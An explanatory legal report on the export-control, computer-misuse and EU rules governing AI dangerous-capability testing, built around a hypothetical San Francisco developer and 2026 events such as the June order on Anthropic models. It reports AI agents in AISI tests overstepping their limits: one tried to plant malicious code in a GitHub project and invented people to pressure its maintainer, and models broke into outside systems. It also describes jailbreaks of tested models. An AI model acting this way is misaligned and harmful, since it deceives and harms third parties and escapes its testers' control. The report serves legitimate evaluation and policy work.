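# Where AI Dangerous-Capability Tests Can Lawfully Be Run, Shared and Published

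## What a test involves and which laws can reach it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give real help with serious harm, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The developer, the company that trains the model and controls access to it, usually runs these tests before release and often asks outsiders to run them too. Testers try to get the most harmful output the model can produce, often with its safeguards switched off, and record its responses. Export controls, secrecy rules, criminal law on illegal content and computer-misuse law all restrict parts of this work. Legislators wrote most of these rules with arms dealers, spies and hackers in mind, and the rules differ from country to country.

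### How testers work

In a benchmark test, every model gets the same list of prompts and a program scores the answers, so results can be compared across models. In red-teaming, people try to make a model produce harmful output or get past its safeguards in order to find weaknesses, and they change their prompts as they learn what works. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes four steps that fit most red-teaming exercises. The team (1) forms and sets its objectives, (2) writes and enters attack prompts, (3) works out which attacks produced something harmful, and (4) acts on the findings and perhaps publishes them.

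Tests in biology mix the two methods. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes testers who ask a model short-answer questions about biological weapons and have it design pathogen sequences and draft the accompanying laboratory protocols. They also ask it to engineer harmless organisms as stand-ins for new threats, hold long conversations with it to judge whether an attacker would gain skill from them, and record how easily a cleverly worded prompt defeats the safeguards.

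To test hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks and gives an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran one such challenge 122 times across seven models in the exercise described in its *Incident Report* of August 2026.

For legal purposes the method matters less than the material, because most of the rules attach to a thing that somebody holds or hands over. A test uses or produces these:

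- Access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade it by depth. With black-box access a tester can put questions and read answers; grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings; white-box access opens them fully. None of these need involve handing over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it without the developer. The weights can stay on the developer's servers throughout, although a tester with deep access might be able to reconstruct some of them.
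- Questions and answer keys. A good answer key for a test about toxins is itself a collection of correct statements about toxins.
- Model outputs. Nobody knows their legal status until they exist. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, a model trained entirely on public data can combine it into something new, and the new thing may be controlled information even though its ingredients were not.
- Transcripts, which record prompts and answers together. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed ones can contain facts about specific pathogens or ways around a safeguard.
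- Exploit code, that is, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. A hacking test may succeed precisely because the model has written some that works.
- A report, often in a full version for the developer and a shorter one for everybody else.

### Who tests, and why the work crosses borders

Developers test their models with their own teams and hire private evaluators, including Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights for biology. They also give two government bodies access to their models. AISI, now part of the Cabinet Office according to its government page, says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart is CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department that was renamed CAISSI in 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre runs on $10 million a year,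 has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. CAISI was still testing in May 2026, when it reported more than 40 completed evaluations and noted that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none.

AISI lacks direct regulatory powers and no developer has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as the newsletter Transformer explained in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Both can therefore test only what developers agree to show them, on terms that the developers can withdraw.

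Testing can cross borders because the models and the people who can test them are often in different countries. AISI tests American models from Britain. American developers also need foreign specialists, since many of the leading experts on biological threats come from Canada, the UK and the EU. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science*, on gaps that AI opens in DNA-synthesis screening, that was written by researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. A developer that staffed its tests only with Americans would learn less about its model.

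Testers rarely have time to resolve legal questions once a test has begun. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An American export licence can take a month or more, so a tester who learns she needs one only when the test starts will probably have finished or abandoned the test before the licence arrives.

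A developer planning a test abroad has to consider what its government wants as well as what the law allows, because informal requests can also keep a model from foreign testers. In June 2026, temporary US export restrictions shut foreign users out of two Anthropic models. That was a legal measure, but the events of September were less formal. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico's sources, as relayed in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official called this standing policy. The White House had reversed the block by 11 October, according to Butcher (2026), *UK to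 call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, a second-hand account that draws on the *Telegraph*.

### Running, passing on, publishing

The law treats running a test, sharing its findings with particular people and publishing them as separate acts, and permission for one does not extend to the next.

Running a test can be an offence even if nobody shares the results. Ofcom gave the clearest example in 2024. British law made it a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so a company that tested directly whether its model would generate such images risked prosecution, whatever its motives. A less stark example is a hacking test that accesses someone else's computer without permission, which can also be an offence.

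Export controls matter most when testers share their findings. An American tester may lawfully create and read a transcript but may need a licence before showing it to a foreign colleague. The tester may need one even if the colleague is in the United States, because US rules treat disclosure to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the official text from the Commerce Department bureau that administers them, generally excludes unclassified know-how once it is available to the public without restriction. Confidential test results do not qualify for this exclusion, even though keeping a dangerous finding within a small circle is usually the responsible thing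 to do. Other laws can still restrict publication, and for illegal images or nuclear secrets, publication generally attracts the heaviest restrictions.

### Five facts that bring a law into play

Whether a country's law applies to a test depends on the tester's location and nationality, where the model comes from, where any affected computer or victim is, and where the results are read.

International law is fairly permissive, allowing a state to regulate conduct with which it has a "genuine connection". Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists the traditional kinds of connection: territory, effects felt in the territory, the nationality of the person acting, the nationality of the victim, the security of the state, and a short list of universal crimes such as piracy. A state's laws do not always reach as far as international law permits. American courts, for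 example, presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The five facts therefore show which countries' laws need checking, but whether a particular statute applies depends on its wording.

Where the tester sits is the easy one. A person in London is under British law, whoever owns the model and whoever pays.

The EAR cover certain activities of "U.S. persons" connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons wherever those persons are, so they can apply to a U.S. tester working abroad. For example, they prohibit knowingly giving help that "may assist or benefit" the making of a biological weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a good-faith evaluation should not count as that kind of help, which seems right, but the bureau had issued no guidance confirming this when they wrote in December 2025.

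The model's origin is not on the traditional list of bases for jurisdiction, where the closest is perhaps state security. The EAR nevertheless cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located", according to BIS's text. An American model, or American know-how about toxins, can therefore remain subject to the regulations after it leaves the country, although an item can be subject to them without needing a licence.

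The location of an affected computer or victim can bring a test under the law of a country the testers never considered. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, for instance, can apply simply because the computer somebody meant to break into was in the country. Testers may have little control over this. In July 2026, AISI found that agents it had given internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, the code-hosting platform, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The tester was a British government body, the models came from two American companies, and the people the agents targeted could have been anywhere. A developer can settle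 the other four facts before a test begins, but if an agent has open internet access, the developer may not learn where the affected computers or victims are until afterwards.

The place where results are read matters because laws can also apply to receiving or storing a file. A transcript made lawfully in one country may be unlawful to hold in another. Under US export rules, the reader's nationality can matter as well as their location, as with deemed exports.

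Several of these facts usually hold at once. Suppose an American biologist in San Francisco is testing an American model's knowledge of toxins and moves the work to London to avoid American export rules. American law still applies through her nationality and the model's origin, and British law now also applies to what she does there and what she keeps on her laptop. The move would have achieved more for a Canadian testing a French model in California, whose only link to American law may have been the location.

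Customary international law has no rule for deciding which country's law gives way when their claims compete, according to Transnational Litigation Blog. Under BIS's text, complying with the EAR does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law. The biologist has to satisfy both countries' laws, and if one requires what the other forbids, she may have to drop that part of the test.

### A case to follow

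In a hypothetical case, a developer in San Francisco wants to know whether a model it has trained but not yet released is dangerous. Two biologists, one Canadian and one Singaporean, will test the model at the developer's office. AISI and a contractor in London will also test it. Afterwards, the developer wants to publish a report and inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

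Nobody in this example means any harm, but each participant raises at least one further legal question. The two biologists stay in California, but their nationalities matter, and the law may treat them differently. The contractor has obligations under British law that the developer cannot waive by contract. The AI Office may receive something that needs a licence even though it never handles the model. The developer has to settle the following questions, roughly in this order.

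| Step | People and places | What to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the model | Contractor in London; AISI | Whether each may use it from Britain, how deep the access goes, and whether the weights stay in San Francisco |
| Staffing the biology tests | Canadian and Singaporean biologists in San Francisco | Which prompts, answer keys and outputs each may see, and whether either needs a licence first |
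| Choosing the subjects | All the testers | Whether to test for nuclear knowledge, illegal images or terrorist material at all, and if so who may do it and where |
| Running the hacking tests | Whoever runs the agent; owners of any computer it can reach | Which systems the agent may touch, with whose permission, and whether it gets internet access |
| Passing on findings | Contractor, AISI, the AI Office | Who receives transcripts or working exploit code, and who receives only a summary |
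| Publishing | Readers everywhere | What the report must leave out, and who has to clear it beforehand |

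## Getting access to a US model from abroad

The San Francisco developer in the hypothetical case wants a contractor in London to test its model. It could send the contractor a copy of the weights, or keep the weights at home and give the contractor an account to query the model from London. Until June 2026, sending the weights would probably have been an export under American law, but opening the account would not have been. Then the Commerce Department required a licence merely to use two Anthropic models. It dropped the requirement 18 days later and left open whether it had the power to impose it.

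### Remote use before June 2026

Long before the question arose for AI models, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that using software over the internet is not an export as long as the supplier transfers no technology or source code. It gave this advice in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that companies relied widely on the opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. BIS applied the same reasoning to rented computers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm briefing, quotes its advice that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology.

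The rule on deemed exports supports the same conclusion, because it applies only to a release of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release and that merely potential access is not one either. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. A person who puts questions to a model sees even less, because she never sees the model's weights, architecture or any of its code.

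Weights are different, because whoever receives them has the working model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export controls, and Harvard Law Review treats direct access to them as probably a release.

Whether someone needs a licence to send model weights abroad often depends on a US list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Biden administration created an entry for certain model weights, ECCN 4E091, in its AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. Four months later, under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS never enforced it and formally removed the entry in November 2026.

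The exclusion for published material generally covers weights that anyone may download, but the developer in the hypothetical case has not released its model.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, shortly after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company, privately, that a particular item now needs an export licence. According to Just Security, BIS had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

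Lutnick told Anthropic that, "until further notice", it must apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully keep using the models, but Anthropic could not quickly separate them from other users, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. It left its other models running.

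The letter stated its purpose but gave little evidence. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

Rozenshtein summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way past its safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon and the export order was a reluctant last resort.

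Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak,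 one that opens up a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a technique that finds trivial flaws in one codebase might find serious ones in another, and Anthropic expected somebody to discover a universal jailbreak eventually. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how dangerous this one was, because each side characterised the demonstration without reproducing it. Sacks's account explains the order on Fable 5 better than the order on Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos 5.

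The US eased its controls on Mythos 5 first and kept those on Fable 5 in place. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for entities listed in an annex to a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

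A letter of 30 June withdrew the requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick based the withdrawal on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

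The word "circumstances" could mean almost anything. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also did not bind the government in its dealings with any other developer.

A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler was asked what would happen if the next company declined to take part, and he replied that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer deciding whether to join would be wise to treat that as a warning.

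### Did the law support it?

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both provisions can restrict an export, but they don't establish that answering a foreigner's question is one.

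The order's most serious weakness is that remote use may transfer nothing, which would leave no export for either provision to restrict. This is why the old advisory opinions matter. The government's best reply is probably that enough access amounts to a transfer of the technology, because a user can put an enormous number of questions to a model and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

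Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a deemed export, since handing over object code is excluded even though the recipient could laboriously reverse engineer it. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a distiller trains on the answers themselves. Still, distillation takes a huge number of queries. That might justify a limit on heavy or suspicious use, but it hardly explains why one engineer in Toronto needed a licence to ask one question.

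Rozenshtein also considered whether the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, a question that matters more for tests in biology and chemistry. The theory that they are does little to support the June order, which named the models rather than any particular kind of answer.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had still not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. The bill's existence does not prove that BIS lacked this power, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. But BIS had itself urged Congress to pass the bill, which is awkward for the government.

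The emerging-technology provision raises its own difficulties. The 2018 Act defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, and Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which the models were necessary. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before it identified the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters did not need one. He may be right about section 744.22(b), which provides for individual notices, but his answer is less convincing for section 4817 if, as the four members assumed, the statute required the process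 first.

The objection to the military-intelligence provision is that it concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but still found the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

The government's position has some merit, because Section 744.22(b) concerns diversion, and a person in Moscow can use an account that somebody opened in Ottawa. Anthropic admitted that it could not tell its users apart, so it could not promise to keep Russians out. But this argument does not apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company presumably knew by name. The government exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

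The order looks legally defensible as applied to foreign employees who could handle the weights, but weak as applied to customers abroad who could only type prompts. On 15 June, before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use counted as an export. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

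On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington, in a case that might have settled the matter. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 overnight and that the company asked the judge to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

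Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The court therefore did not rule in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* on whether access is an export. BIS could still send the same letter to another developer, which would have to obey it while arguing the question from the beginning.

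### The November rule on computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers remote access to chips, not to models. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies even though BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

The same rule removed ECCN 4E091, leaving no entry on the control list specifically for model weights. Unpublished American weights can still be subject to the EAR. Sending them abroad may require a licence because of who will receive them or what the recipient will do with them, or because BIS has said so by letter.

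The rule's main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting time on the most advanced chips, which BIS had barred them from obtaining. Many apparently did so through data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere in the region. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports to those countries rose as sales to China fell.

Under new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance" (TPP), to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China.

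A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to a little over 750 H100s. According to WilmerHale, the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order.

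Suppose a Chinese company rents 64 H100s in a London data centre to run a dangerous-capability evaluation. The chips total about 1 million TPP, or 8 to 9 per cent of the limit. But the limit applies to all the computing power the data centre supplies to the company, so if the company already rents 700 H100s there for its ordinary business, the extra 64 take it over the limit. Shortening the test would not obviously help, since TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long anyone uses them.

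Splitting the work between buildings may not help either, because BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. The rule also covers computing power supplied "for" a listed company through a third party. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the example in the rule's preamble of a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a British evaluator that only tests a Chinese company's model on rented chips.

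Even a small test could raise a licensing problem in a small data centre. BIS claims that an older rule, section 744.23, already required a licence for chips sent to a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. If a data centre had only 100 H100s and a Chinese company used 64 of them, BIS could invoke that reading even though the test is far below 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about such past arrangements contestable.

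The November rule is on firmer legal ground than the June letter in one respect, because it attaches the licence requirement to chips, and nobody doubts that sending a chip abroad is an export. The rule makes a bolder legal claim about chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Frankfurt starts supplying a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. A data centre that was already doing this before 19 November has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS can do all of this without the Remote Access Security Act.

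None of this stops the London contractor from using the San Francisco developer's model, because the model runs on the developer's own servers in California and no chip has to leave the country. The rule would matter if the developer wanted to run the test on servers abroad, since it would then have to find out whether the data centre supplied Chinese companies and how much. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is a US company or has a US parent and the supplier files reports. That requirement depends on the chip's destination, so it does not affect the Singaporean biologist working in San Francisco.

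### Opening the London account

The contractor cannot check for itself whether BIS has restricted the model, because is-informed letters are private. It has to ask. The developer, for its part, should establish the following before it creates the account:

- Whether it has received a letter covering this model, or has given the government any undertaking about who may use it before release. Anthropic's commitments of June extend to future models, so an undertaking about an old model may affect a new one.
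- What will actually travel to London. If the contractor only sends prompts and reads answers, the advisory opinions support opening the account without a licence for the access itself. A copy of the weights or the source code is a different matter, and the developer should classify it under the EAR before sending it. If the contractor gets such deep access that it could reconstruct some of the weights, the developer needs legal advice, because BIS wrote those opinions well before anybody tested models in this way.
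- Who the contractor is. The developer needs to know who owns it, where its ultimate parent is, which nationalities its testers hold and whether it works for a military intelligence service. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider internal controls for establishing users' nationality, in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).
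- Where the chips are. If the contractor wants to run anything on rented servers outside the United States, the developer should ask who else uses them.

Given these answers, an independent British company with an ordinary account will usually be able to run the test. Whether the contractor may see everything the model produces still depends on the subject of the test, and the developer could still receive an informal request like the one the White House made in September about AISI.

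They also do not prevent another cutoff like the one on 12 June. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, which was 10:21 on a Friday night in London. If the contractor had left an agent working through a hacking exercise over the weekend, the agent would have lost its model partway through, probably with nobody watching. AISI would also have lost access, and so would any foreign engineer on the developer's own staff who kept the test running. The Canadian and Singaporean biologists in San Francisco would have lost it too, unless they were permanent residents.

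The developer might be able to keep its American testers working. Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it could not sort so many customers by nationality. A developer with an unreleased model and a few dozen named users could sort them in an afternoon if it had already recorded their citizenship and residence status.

The London contractor would have to wait, since a licence might well take longer to arrive than the order lasted. The June order lasted 18 days, or about 12 British working days. A contractor with 20 working days for its test would have lost more than half of them, and one with less than a week could not have run the test at all. The partial exemption of 26 June would not have helped, because it covered American organisations and their staff.

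The contractor could probably still read the transcripts it already had, because the June order named the models and not their answers. However, a partly completed benchmark is of limited use. If the developer tightens the model's safeguards to satisfy the government before access resumes, the contractor cannot combine the new answers with the old ones and will have to repeat at least part of the test. The contract should therefore specify who stops a run when an order arrives, who keeps the logs, and whether the contractor gets the lost testing days back before the developer releases the model.

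## Giving outside evaluators and foreign governments access

An outside body can test a model under a private contract, under a voluntary agreement between the developer and a government institute, or under a law that requires the developer to give access. In the hypothetical case, the London contractor has a contract and AISI has a voluntary agreement. The developer only plans to inform the EU's AI Office, but since 2 August 2026 that office has had the legal power to demand access to models.

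| | Private contract | Voluntary agreement | Article 92 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A company or research group that the developer picks | AISI or CAISI | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| What they get | Anything from a remote account to internal records in the developer's office | Usually a model before release, often with its safeguards off | Whatever suits the evaluation, up to source code, weights and everything an employee can see |
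| Who can end it | Either side, as the contract provides | Either side; the developer need only hold back its next model | The Commission; the developer can ask for more time or go to court |
| Notice | As the contract provides | The law requires none | The Commission sets the deadline for opening the model |

A US export order like the one of June 2026 could interrupt any of these overnight.

### How much the tester sees

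Black-box access sometimes includes the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer. A grey-box tester also sees internal numbers, which may include the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, to find out whether a little extra training brings out an ability that questions alone did not reveal.

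Testers also need time, and information about how the developer built and tested the model. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, which they believe match the code's standards. They suggest black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a big jump in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information when the decision to release depends on the result.

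Deeper access makes tests less likely to miss something, but it also makes leaks more damaging. A tester who sees a model's output probabilities can sometimes work out its size and architecture, and a malicious tester could use a model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack. Developers can reduce these risks with interfaces that offer tools for deeper testing without handing over the weights, accounts that expire automatically, and supervised reading rooms for documents.

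The depth of access also matters under export law. The old BIS advice on remote use does not cover reading source code, and it is unclear how it applies to a model's internal numbers. A contract should list each kind of access separately, so that a licensing problem with one does not delay the others.

Testers may also need access more than once. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The voluntary agreement had given AISI access to the model but no right to test it again.

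### Britain, September to December 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, although AISI had tested an early version of Mythos in April. AISI found that the early version was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts. Anthropic gave no public explanation for the change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

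In a letter quoted by ITPro, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Only days earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so at this stage the lack of access could have been one company's decision about one model.

The White House asked for US authorities to be allowed to test three models first: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies released all three on 22 September. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately. In its statement, the British government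 praised its cooperation with the US and the two companies but did not mention the request.

The request was not a published legal order. The reports mention no statute, licence requirement or penalty, and the companies could probably have refused without breaking any law. But the same administration had cut off two Anthropic models in June, so a refusal would have been risky. The request was also hard to challenge because it was informal, with no published criteria or expiry date.

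It is unclear how new the policy was. A senior US official had called it standing policy, but AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra. Both can be true if American testers had already seen Astra.

The *Telegraph* reported the reversal on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, whereas the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

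Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

AISI's own tests are the best evidence that access resumed. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. AISI published the results on 1 December.

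The test, Zero Energy, simulates the well-defended network of a fictional research company. AISI spent five months building it and had expected no public model to complete it in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts but took a median of 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

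Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These caveats affect what the results imply about real networks, but not the point about access, because a month after the reported reversal, one of the two companies gave AISI an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The results do not include Anthropic's models, although AISI plans to test other companies' models.

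### What the EU can demand

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the developer supplied under Article 91 is insufficient. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate their systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to comply.

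Article 92 mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let other programs query the model), source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, gives the details. The Commission can ask for the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

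The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or take them directly from the scientific panel. It must consider their security arrangements and whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. That may be a problem, because many of the most experienced evaluators work with the developers. The developer can object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent.

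Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before imposing one, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the EU market sooner, if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the Act.

It is doubtful whether Article 92 covers the San Francisco developer's model before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the power as extending to unreleased models, but the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore think the Act does not apply to the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

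A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, took a position in between, saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. On that view, a single hacking test that goes wrong could bring the developer's testing under the Act.

### What the EU has obtained so far

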